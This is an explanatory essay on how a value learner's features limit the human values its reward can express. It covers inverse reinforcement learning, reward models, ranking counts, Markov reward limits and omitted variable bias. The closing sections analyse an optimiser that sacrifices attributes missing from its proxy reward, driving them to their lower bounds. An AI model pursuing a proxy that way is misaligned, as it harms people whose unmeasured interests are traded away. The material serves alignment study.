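# How a learner's features limit the human values it can represent

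## What is a feature space, and how does it limit a value learner?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what people want from evidence, such as their behaviour or judgements, instead of having a programmer write it down in advance. Most methods store the result as a reward function, a rule that gives every situation (or every answer a chatbot might produce) a number, with higher numbers for what people prefer. The rule takes a description of the situation as its input. A driving program might use its own speed and the gap to the car ahead, and a language model uses a few thousand numbers that its network computes from a text. The description limits what the system can learn to value, because two situations with the same description must get the same reward.

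A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation or response that a learner can use, such as the distance to the kerb or the number of words in an answer. The feature map, written $\phi$, is the function that turns a situation or response $x$ into the list of numbers the learner receives, and the feature space is the set of all the lists that $\phi$ can produce. A learned reward then has the form

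$$r(x) = g(\phi(x)),$$

where $g$ is whatever function the learner fits on top. In the simplest case $g$ is a weighted sum, $r(x) = w\cdot\phi(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(x)$, and learning means finding the weights.

The hypothesis space is the set of all reward functions the learner could end up with, given its features and the form of its model. A neural network has a far larger hypothesis space than a weighted sum over the same features, but neither can assign different rewards to inputs with identical feature values: if $\phi(x) = \phi(y)$, then $g(\phi(x)) = g(\phi(y))$ for every function $g$. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain this limit in terms of basis functions. Spanning every possible reward would take infinitely many of them, and choosing a finite list of features truncates that set, however powerful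 the function applied to those features.

### What "human values" means in this setting

In the technical literature, "human values" usually means a preference ordering over outcomes or responses. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that such an ordering leaves out why one option is better, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and richer concepts such as helpfulness or honesty. Adding helpfulness as a feature would move most of the difficulty into computing $\phi$, because judging whether an action helped someone involves estimating what that person was trying to do.

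The ordering may also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedoms. This person may find neither option better, nor the two equally good. A reward function cannot express that because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare options for training data generally have to choose one, which tends to hide the incompleteness.

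Human preferences may also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons. It cites survey research in which people who were asked the same question again months later answered essentially at random. It also acknowledges that many judgements, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse response, probably rest on stable preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat preferences as uniform and static, which also hides disagreement between people.

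So "the true reward", a phrase common in the technical papers, is a convenient fiction for an ordering that is tidy enough on the cases at hand. It is still useful for studying limits, because a learner whose features cannot express a tidy ordering is unlikely to do better with an untidy one.

### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem formally, and used a linear approximation when there were too many situations to give each its own reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) built a method on hand-picked features. Its motivating example was highway driving. A competent driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight liking for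 the middle lane, but could not state the weights. The designer therefore supplies $\phi$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 for each state $s$ of the road, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The method assumes that the true reward is $R^*(s) = w^*\cdot\phi(s)$ for some unknown $w^*$. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng remark that the "true" reward in driving is perhaps our personal happiness, which is hard to write as a function of states.

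Linearity allows a shortcut. Add up each feature over a drive, giving later moments less weight, and average over many drives. The result is a vector $\mu(\pi)$, the feature expectations of the driving policy $\pi$, and the policy's total expected reward is simply $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If a learned policy has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, then for any weights of length at most 1

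$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \le \epsilon,$$

so the policy does almost as well as the expert without anyone having found $w^*$. Abbeel and Ng say plainly that their algorithm may never recover it.

The guarantee depends on how well the features capture the true reward. Suppose the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s) + e(s)$, where $e(s)$ is the part that the features miss. Abbeel and Ng show that the learned policy then falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest absolute value of $e(s)$. They call this a graceful degradation, which it is when $e$ is small. But if $\phi$ leaves out pedestrians, $e$ is very large in the states that matter most, and the bound guarantees almost nothing about how the policy behaves there.

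Abbeel and Ng's experiments could not show this limit. One of them used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks with one feature per block, so the learner could not distinguish two cells in the same block. This did no harm because they had also generated the true reward block by block.

### Learning from comparisons

For language models the usual evidence is a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. A reward model is a model trained on such preferences to score responses; developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. It starts from a base model, meaning a language model already pretrained on large amounts of text. The prompt and response go in as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the network computes a vector at every position, and the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes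 it, discards the output at every position except the last. The vector at that last position, called the last hidden state or the embedding, is $\phi$. A final layer, the reward head, turns it into one score:

$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h(x,y),$$

with $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response and $h$ the embedding. This is Abbeel and Ng's formula again, except that no designer chose the features.

Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. The probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is then $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss on a pair where they did prefer $y^+$ is

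$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a real pair of responses to a prompt asking what mitochondria do. One response calls them the powerhouses of the cell, and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scores it 1.23. The other is a long-winded passage about building proteins, which scores −0.92. The difference of 2.15 gives a probability of about 0.896 that people prefer the first response, and a loss of about 0.11. If they had preferred the second, the loss would have been about 2.26. Two equal scores always give a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Adding ten to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, since both depend only on the difference.

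The powerhouse answer is both more accurate and more concise than the other answer, so its score of 2.15 could reflect correctness, brevity or both. Huo and colleagues use the pair to make this point.

$\phi$ limits a reward model more firmly when training cannot change $\phi$. *OR Else* (2026) froze a small Llama model and trained only a modest neural network on top of its 2,048-number embedding, so the reward model could not learn to distinguish texts that the embedding merged. It also cut each text at 512 tokens, so differences in the discarded part could not affect the score. *CRISP* (2026) trained the base model and the reward head together, which makes the hypothesis space much larger because the pretrained embedding is only a starting point. Even then, a fact about the user that nobody typed into the prompt cannot affect the score, however long the model trains.

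### Three ways to miss accuracy

An invented case shows how a value can fail to get into the learned reward. People judge an assistant's answers on accuracy alone, while the learner receives two features, length and politeness. Every training pair sets a long answer (length 1) against a short one (length 0). Both are equally polite and exactly one is accurate. People always pick the accurate one, which is the long one in 80% of pairs. With a weight $w$ on length, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

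$$-0.8\ln\sigma(w) - 0.2\ln\sigma(-w).$$

The average loss is smallest at $w = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, where it is 0.50, compared with 0.693 for a learner that ignores length. Training therefore produces a reward for length, even though nobody in the example cares about length. A right answer and a wrong answer of equal length and politeness get the same score, and neither a larger network on top of the same two numbers nor a million more pairs would separate them. This problem is called misspecification, which means that the true reward is not in the hypothesis space. Fixing it requires a new feature, or a feature map that training can change.

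Misspecification also has a wider meaning in this field. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, use the word whenever the true model lies outside the family under consideration, and much of their concern is with the assumed link between values and behaviour. For example, if someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a learner that assumes the person knew it was closed infers that they like walking. A perfect list of features would not prevent this mistake. It is a separate problem from having features that cannot express the reward, though the two can occur together.

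Suppose the learner gets a third feature, a noisy accuracy signal that favours the accurate answer in 90% of pairs. The learner still cannot represent accuracy exactly, so some misspecification remains, and the best available reward puts all its weight on the signal. If the signal happens to favour the long answer in every pair of a fresh training batch, only the sum of the weights on length and the signal affects the loss. Any split that adds up to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ reaches the same minimum loss, about 0.33. But the splits give very different predictions for a new pair in which the signal favours the short answer. The predicted probability that people prefer the short answer is 0.9 with all the weight on the signal and 0.1 with all of it on length. This is called underdetermination, which means that several rewards in the hypothesis space fit the data equally well. More pairs of the same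 kind would not distinguish between these rewards, but pairs in which the signal favours the short answer would.

Ng and Russell called an extreme form of this problem degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person might do. To break ties, they chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. But if two rewards fit the same data and lie a distance $\delta$ apart, any reward the rule chooses must be at least $\delta/2$ from one of them, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the invented case, the compromise is to split the weights evenly, which does no better than chance on the new pair.

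In a third batch of pairs, the signal favours the short answer half the time and is right in 90% of pairs whichever answer it favours. Only one reward now fits the data best, with a weight of 2.20 on the signal and zero on length. A linear learner that receives the three numbers directly will find this reward, given enough pairs, because the loss has a single lowest point. If a network has to compute the signal from the text, training may still settle on length, because length is easier to extract than accuracy. A learner's tendency to settle on some hypotheses rather than others is called its inductive bias.

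Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured this tendency by separating a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built synthetic data in which one feature indicated the label 90% of the time and a second, less reliable feature was far more prominent in the input. When the second feature was prominent enough, deep networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. The experiments used classifiers of synthetic vectors and images, so applying the result to reward models requires separate evidence.

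In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, with the same data and loss. One version computed the reward with a linear head on the embedding, and the other computed it from the probability the language model gives to the response. The probability-based version relied more on the particular words used and was less robust to paraphrased or translated responses, but it held up as well or better when the responses shifted to mathematics and code. Since the data were identical, the difference must come from how each version computes and learns its reward.

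The three failures can look the same from outside, because in each the assistant drifts towards long answers. Their remedies can also conflict, since adding features reduces misspecification but leaves more rewards that fit the data. Bobu and colleagues raise this problem with systems that learn rewards from raw sensor readings, which need large amounts of varied data to rule out the wrong rewards. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues in general for combining a flexible hypothesis space with a soft preference for simple solutions, rather than placing a hard restriction on what the model can represent. That seems sound advice for predicting data, but whether it suits learning values depends on whether what people care about is simpler, in the learner's features, than the things that happen to accompany it, and length is much simpler than accuracy.

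## Which preferences can a given set of features express?

A learner that prefers simple rewards can choose only among the rewards its features can express. Even if a single person has a complete and stable ranking of outcomes, as most technical papers assume, there may be no reward function that reproduces it. The cause can be the feature map, the form of the reward or, for behaviour that unfolds over time, the way the learner adds up rewards.

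### Outcomes with the same features

Outcomes with the same feature values get the same score. Ten yes/no features have at most 1,024 combinations of values, so among any 1,025 outcomes at least two get the same score. Adding features computed from the ten, such as products, cannot separate outcomes that match on all ten, because distinguishing them requires new information from the outcomes themselves.

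Merging also distorts comparisons with outcomes outside the group. Suppose that $\phi$ merges accurate and inaccurate answers, and that people always prefer an accurate answer to a refusal and a refusal to an inaccurate answer. If 80% of the answers compared with refusals in the training data are accurate, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores every answer $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ above a refusal, even the inaccurate ones. If only 20% are accurate, it scores every answer 1.39 below a refusal. The score of an inaccurate answer therefore depends on the proportion of accurate answers in the training data.

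A neural network rarely gives two different texts exactly the same embedding, so exact merging in reward models mostly concerns things that never reach the network, such as text beyond a length limit. Two texts can still have very similar embeddings. If the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in feature space, then

$$|r(x) - r(y)| \le L\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|.$$

A steep reward, with a large $L$, can separate two answers that lie close together, but it may also react strongly to other small differences, including ones nobody cares about.

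### Rankings that a weighted sum cannot produce

A linear reward can fail to express a preference even when every outcome has its own feature vector. For example, a learner might describe four pieces of advice by their frankness and warmth, each from 0 to 1. Three have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the fourth is moderately frank and warm, at $(0.4, 0.4)$. Someone who values balance might well prefer the fourth, but no weighted sum of the two features can score it above all the others. The fourth vector equals 0.4 times the first plus 0.4 times the second plus 0.2 times the third, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

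Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, used a picture of this kind, with one point inside a triangle of three others, and counted the rankings that remain. His example was an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. Geometrically, the reward $w\cdot\phi(x)$ projects every outcome onto the direction $w$ and reads off the order. Two outcomes tie when $w$ is perpendicular to the difference between their vectors. The ties therefore cut the space of possible weights into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking. For $n$ outcomes with $d$ features in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the number of regions is

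$$Q(n,d) = Q(n-1,d) + (n-1)\,Q(n-1,d-1),$$

with $Q(2,d) = 2$ and $Q(n,1) = 2$. The recursion comes from adding one outcome at a time. The new outcome can tie with each of the $n-1$ old ones, which adds $n-1$ cuts. The old cuts divide each new cut into $Q(n-1,d-1)$ pieces, and every piece splits one region in two. The new cuts create no further regions where they cross one another, because if the new outcome ties with two old ones, those two also tie with each other, and that boundary was already there.

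Ten responses have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible rankings. With two features, the formula gives $Q(10,2) = Q(9,2) + 9\,Q(9,1) = 72 + 18 = 90$. Turning the weight vector through a full circle gives the same count, because each of the 45 pairs ties twice and the ranking changes at each tie. With three features, $Q(10,3) = Q(9,3) + 9\,Q(9,2) = 1{,}094 + 648 = 1{,}742$.

| Features | Available rankings of ten responses | Share of all rankings |
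|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 1,814,400 |
| 2 | 90 | 1 in 40,320 |
| 3 | 1,742 | about 1 in 2,083 |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

A learner with at least $n-1$ features can express every ranking of $n$ outcomes in general position. With fewer features, it can express only some of them.

Hand-picked features often allow fewer rankings than the formula gives, because their values form regular patterns. Edelman (2000), in *Ordering points by linear functionals*, proved an upper bound that holds for any arrangement of points, but regular arrangements can fall well short of it. For example, two yes/no features place four outcomes at the corners of a square, which allows 8 rankings instead of 12. Suppose the features are whether a remark is blunt and whether the listener asked for bluntness. The remark matches the listener's preference if it is blunt to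 someone who asked or tactful to someone who did not. A weighted sum gives bluntness the same value whether or not the listener asked for it, so the scores of the two matched outcomes add up to the same total as those of the two mismatched ones. It therefore cannot rank both matched outcomes above both mismatched ones.

The count changes if people rank outcomes by how close they are to an ideal point, such as a favourite mixture of frankness and warmth. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in R^d*, restate Good and Tideman's 1977 theorem, which gives the largest possible number of such rankings. For ten outcomes and two features, it is 916. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, use Cover's recursion for these distance rankings but start it from $Q(1,d) = 1$ and $Q(n,0) = 1$, so their $Q$ differs from his. The 916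 rankings include the 90 linear ones, because a very distant ideal point ranks outcomes just as a fixed direction does. They also include the ranking that puts balanced advice first.

### Values that depend on the past

Features that describe only the present can also fail to capture promises and consent. Surgery can leave the same scars whether the patient agreed to it or refused, so a description of the patient's present condition can be identical in both cases.

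In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is usually Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such rewards can express every task. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing an action in each state), an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Under each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

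Their smallest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable behaviours are those that choose a different action in each state. A promise has the same structure. A robot promises a parcel to either Ana or Ben, then hands it to one of them. The state at the second step records that the robot is holding a parcel, but not who was promised it. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the rewards for the two promises, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ the rewards for the two deliveries. The totals for keeping the promise are $p_A + h_A$ and $p_B + h_B$, and the totals for breaking it are $p_A + h_B$ and $p_B + h_A$. Both pairs of totals add up to $p_A + p_B + h_A + h_B$, so the two kept promises cannot both score higher than the two broken ones. Giving the second step less weight or using a larger network does not change this, because the result holds for any values of the four rewards.

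If the second state also records who was promised the parcel, a reward of 1 for delivering to that person and 0 for delivering to the other ranks all four cases correctly. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a later paper by Abel and others resolved the original counterexample by constructing a richer state in this way.

Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is the instruction to pick any direction on a grid and always move that way. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition that this task violates. A set of policies is the set of best policies for some Markov reward only if it can be defined by listing the permitted actions in each state and accepting every policy that keeps to the lists. Since all four directions are acceptable as a first move from any cell, the lists must permit all four everywhere, so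 they also accept policies that change direction from cell to cell. Some ideas of fairness have the same form. A teacher may either accept or refuse late homework, provided that the rule is the same for every pupil, but a reward that is calculated for one pupil at a time cannot express that requirement. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, or require that a scarce good be allocated by lot.

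Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked by computer whether a suitable reward existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies don't represent what people care about well, so the experiment shows only that failures also occur outside specially constructed cases. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who has found a reward that works in one environment therefore cannot assume that any single reward would work in both that environment and the next.

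How much memory does a reward need? Bowling and colleagues show that if it may depend on the entire history, the four standard axioms of expected utility theory are enough. The axioms require preferences to be complete and transitive, to stay the same when one mixes both options with the same third option, and to have no sudden jumps. They guarantee a utility $u$ for every history $h$, and the reward for a new step $t$ is then the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step $t$ in front of two continuations $A$ and $B$ only rescales the difference between them:

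$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

Promises violate the fifth axiom because a promise can reverse the preference between two actions. Delivering to Ana is better than delivering to Ben after a promise to Ana, but worse after a promise to Ben, and no $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 allows both preferences.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so remembering everything soon becomes impractical. With ten possible events per step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of twenty steps. A designer or a learner therefore has to decide what to remember, which is again a choice of features. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) leaves part of that choice to training. Its reward models carry a hidden state from step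 to step, so the score of a moment can depend on earlier ones. The models learn from labels for whole trajectories, which in the experiments came from a program instead of people.

Using a single number for reward also causes part of the limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a Markov reward with several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the parcel case, two running totals are enough. Ana's total rises by one when the robot promises her the parcel and falls by one when she receives it, and Ben's works the same way. If neither total may end below zero, the robot passes only when it keeps its promise. However, Bowling and colleagues point out that preferences of this kind break at least one of their axioms.

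A chatbot's reward model is less limited than the robot because its input is the whole prompt and response. If the prompt contains the earlier conversation, a promise made ten messages ago can affect the score.

### Large embeddings and nonlinear heads

Language models have far more than two or three features. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a weighted sum can rank up to 4,097 responses in any order, provided they are in general position. It can even give them any scores, up to a constant added to all of them, because 4,097 responses have 4,096 independent score differences, one for each weight. The number of features therefore doesn't restrict how a model can order the handful of responses that people usually compare on one prompt.

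A reward model has to handle many prompts with the same weights, though, and there the limit returns. Suppose that people compare one pair of responses on each of $N$ prompts. Every choice requires $w\cdot(h^+ - h^-) > 0$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. In the same paper, Cover relates his rankings to an older count for systems of inequalities like these. Of the $2^N$ possible patterns of choices, a linear head with $d$ features can reproduce

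$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

when the difference vectors are in general position. With $d = 4{,}096$, this is every pattern for up to 4,096 pairs and exactly half of them for 8,192 pairs. For 10,000 pairs it is less than one pattern in $10^{70}$.

Most of those patterns are random noise that no person would produce, so a tiny share of them could still include every ranking that matters. Cover notes that the number of available rankings doesn't depend on where the points lie, as long as they are in general position, but which rankings are available does. An embedding that places helpful answers on one side and unhelpful ones on the other needs only one direction to rank them. We therefore can't tell from the count whether a particular embedding is good enough for a particular person's values.

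Recommender systems offer some evidence that the limit matters in practice. Many of them score an item by taking the dot product of a user's vector and the item's vector, which is a linear reward with the user's vector as $w$. With one dimension, such a system can produce only two rankings, the order of popularity and its reverse. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, trained models with different numbers of dimensions on data about films, songs and consumer products. The models with few dimensions recommended popular items far more heavily. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. When Ohsaka and Togashi repeatedly retrained models on users' reactions to the models' own recommendations,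 the song model with 64 dimensions kept collecting data about only a small part of its catalogue. These systems learned their item vectors from the same feedback as the user vectors, whereas a reward model inherits its embedding from pretraining, so the problem may fade at a different number of dimensions in reward models.

A nonlinear head allows still more rankings. Cover's count also applies here. If a fixed nonlinear function turns $d$ numbers into a longer list of $d'$ numbers, a weighted sum of that list allows $Q(n,d')$ rankings, provided the new points are in general position. In the advice example, adding the product of frankness and warmth as a third feature is enough. The product is 0.16 for the balanced advice and zero for the other three, so a large weight on it puts the balanced advice first. A wide enough network can assign any scores to a finite set of distinct vectors, so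 the only preferences it can't express are those between outcomes that $\phi$ maps to the same vector.

Fine-tuning the base model can separate even some of those, if their texts differ in the part the network receives. Given these replies, the ordering argument fails as a general objection to large reward models. It still applies to short lists of hand-picked features with a linear reward, and to linear heads on a frozen embedding when there are many more comparisons than dimensions.

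General position is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because rounding errors are enough to produce it. If fifty responses differ substantially in three directions and by about a millionth in all the others, every ranking is possible in principle. But most of those rankings would need enormous weights on differences that may be meaningless, and such weights are unlikely to rank new responses well.

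### Expressible but hard to learn

Choosing a reward from a larger space requires more evidence. Each answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, so identifying one of $Q$ rankings can take at least $\log_2 Q$ comparisons. Ranking ten responses can therefore take at least 7 comparisons with two features, and at least 22 when every ranking is possible.

These minimums assume well-chosen questions. Jamieson and Nowak show that an algorithm needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $d\log n$ on average if it skips every pair whose order already follows from earlier answers. Random pairs are much less efficient, because a ranking is identified only by the few comparisons that distinguish it from neighbouring rankings, and a random draw is likely to miss some of them. With ten items and two features, 30 random pairs out of the possible 45 identify the ranking with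 a probability of at most 0.44. A learner that only has to get most pairs right can manage with fewer comparisons, but it may get important pairs wrong.

A large space of possible preferences takes even longer to learn when some answers are false. In *Sorting from Counterexamples*, Alon, Moran and Moran (2026) study a learner that, in each round, proposes a complete ranking, such as a list of nearby restaurants, and receives one pair that is supposedly in the wrong order. Up to $k$ of these corrections may be false. If any ranking of $n$ items is possible, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to $n\log n + nk$. If the ranking comes from a weighted sum of $d$ features, such as price and distance, the number grows no faster than $d^2\log n + dk$. Ignoring constant factors, with a thousand restaurants and four features, each false correction adds about four rounds instead of a thousand.

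The saving depends on the person's ranking being a weighted sum of those four features. If the person also cares whether the kitchen treats its staff decently, and no feature records this, the learner will quickly settle on a ranking that leaves it out.

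## What goes wrong when a feature people care about is missing?

A missing feature can do harm at two points. During learning, the system attributes the missing feature's effects to the features it receives. When it later acts on the learned reward, it may give up what the missing feature measures to get more of what the others measure. An example with two features shows both problems.

Let $x_1$ be the quality of a restaurant's food and $x_2$ how well the kitchen treats its staff, with zero as an ordinary level of each. A person's true reward is $x_1 + 2x_2$, but the learner's only feature is $x_1$. In the restaurants it learns from, good food and decent treatment tend to go together, with $x_2$ averaging half of $x_1$.

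### Credit for the wrong feature

Among restaurants with the same food quality, the true reward averages $x_1 + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 = 2x_1$, so a learner that fits the person's ratings by least squares learns the reward $2x_1$. Its predictions are good, typically off by only 0.2 if staff treatment typically differs from the trend by 0.1. But a unit of better food is itself worth only 1 to this person. The other 1 comes from the better treatment that usually accompanies it.

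Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, give a general formula for cases where the visible inputs $x$ and the missing variables $z$ make separate contributions, $f(x)$ and $h(z)$, that add up. Leaving aside a constant, the best least-squares prediction from $x$ alone is

$$g^*(x) = f(x) + \mathbb{E}[h(z)\mid x].$$

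The last term is the average contribution of the missing variables given the visible ones. The bias vanishes only if this average is zero for every $x$, as it is when $x$ and $z$ are independent. In the restaurant example, the average equals $x_1$, which doubles the weight on $x_1$. In simulations with artificial images, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that the bias remained as the training set grew. Their remedy adds the missing variable to the last layer of the network, which requires data on that variable.

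The bias can even reverse the sign of a learned weight. If the restaurants with the best food treated their staff worst, so that $x_2$ averaged $-x_1$, the learned reward would be $-x_1$ and the learner would avoid good food. The bias can also distort choices between visible features. Suppose the learner gives food a weight of 2 when its true weight is 1, and also sees how quiet the room is, which has a true weight of 1.5 and is unrelated to the other two features. The learner would give up a unit of quiet for a unit of food and predict a gain of 0.5, but the person would lose 0.5 if the staff's treatment stayed the same.

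*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) includes an experiment that separates this problem from the difficulty of acting on incomplete information. In the task, a robot arm feeds a person. A robot trained on a reward learned from preferences succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received every feature that the preferences depended on, and 4.0% when some were hidden. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same features hidden. The robot could therefore do the task without those features, and the failures came from the learned reward. The reward model put too much weight on some of the relevant features it still had, and on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that did not affect the true reward.

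### Pushes that a robot misreads

The same error can happen within seconds when a robot learns from physical corrections. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also happens to bring the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

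The ordinary update rule produces this mistake directly. The robot plans the path with the lowest cost $\theta\cdot\Phi$, where $\Phi$ lists the total of each feature along the path and $\theta$ holds the weights. After a push, it bends the planned path in the direction of the push and compares the totals:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}).$$

If the push lowers the total distance from the table by 2 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, the penalty weight on that distance rises by 0.2 and the robot plans a lower path. Distance from the person is not in $\Phi$, so the update cannot give it any weight.

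Bobu and colleagues first recorded 12 people pushing a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup. They asked people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup, then calculated what the robot would have inferred if it had lacked some of these features. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the other features substantially, because people rarely manage to change just one.

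In a later user study, also with 12 participants, the robot learned during the task. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the feature that participants were trying to correct in only one task of each pair. When the feature was missing, participants also had to correct any unwanted changes that resulted. Everyone tried both the ordinary learning rule and a more cautious one, which learns less from a push when a much easier push would have had the same effect on the known features.

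When the feature was missing, the cautious rule kept the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one, as measured by the features (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two rules did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule, including less need to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). But they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a push protects the weights that were already right but doesn't teach the robot what the push was for. There were only twelve participants, and ten had technical backgrounds.

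### Giving up what the learner cannot see

Now let the learner run a restaurant. Food quality cannot fall below zero, staff treatment cannot fall below −5, and both draw on one budget:

$$x_1 \ge 0,\qquad x_2 \ge -5,\qquad x_1 + x_2 \le 1.$$

The learner maximises $2x_1$, so it diverts as much as it can from the staff to the food. It chooses $(6, -5)$ and predicts a reward of 12, but the true reward is $6 - 10 = -4$. The best available choice is $(0, 1)$, ordinary food from well-treated staff, with a true reward of 2.

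Correcting the learned weight from 2 to 1 would not change this choice, because $x_1$ and $2x_1$ have their maximum at the same point. The learner makes this choice because food and staff compete for the same money and only food appears in its objective. If staff treatment could fall to $-b$, the learner would choose $(1+b, -b)$, for a true reward of $1-b$ and a predicted reward of $2+2b$. Each unit taken from the staff lowers the true reward by 1 and raises the predicted reward by 2.

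*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this situation. A state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. A state $s$ is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$ and each attribute $i$ is at least $b_i$, where the cost function $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and increases strictly in each of those. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraints allow.

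Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lower bound. This holds because, if a left-out attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have finished.

Reaching the lower bounds need not be a disaster, since the bounds might be high. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the result can be arbitrarily bad: for every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction either breaks the constraint $C(s) \le 0$ or brings utility below $u$. This condition holds if and only if, for every $u$, every incomplete proxy and every attribute it leaves out, optimising the proxy eventually brings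 true utility down to $u$ or below whenever that attribute's lower bound is low enough. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Under some further assumptions, it is enough that the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

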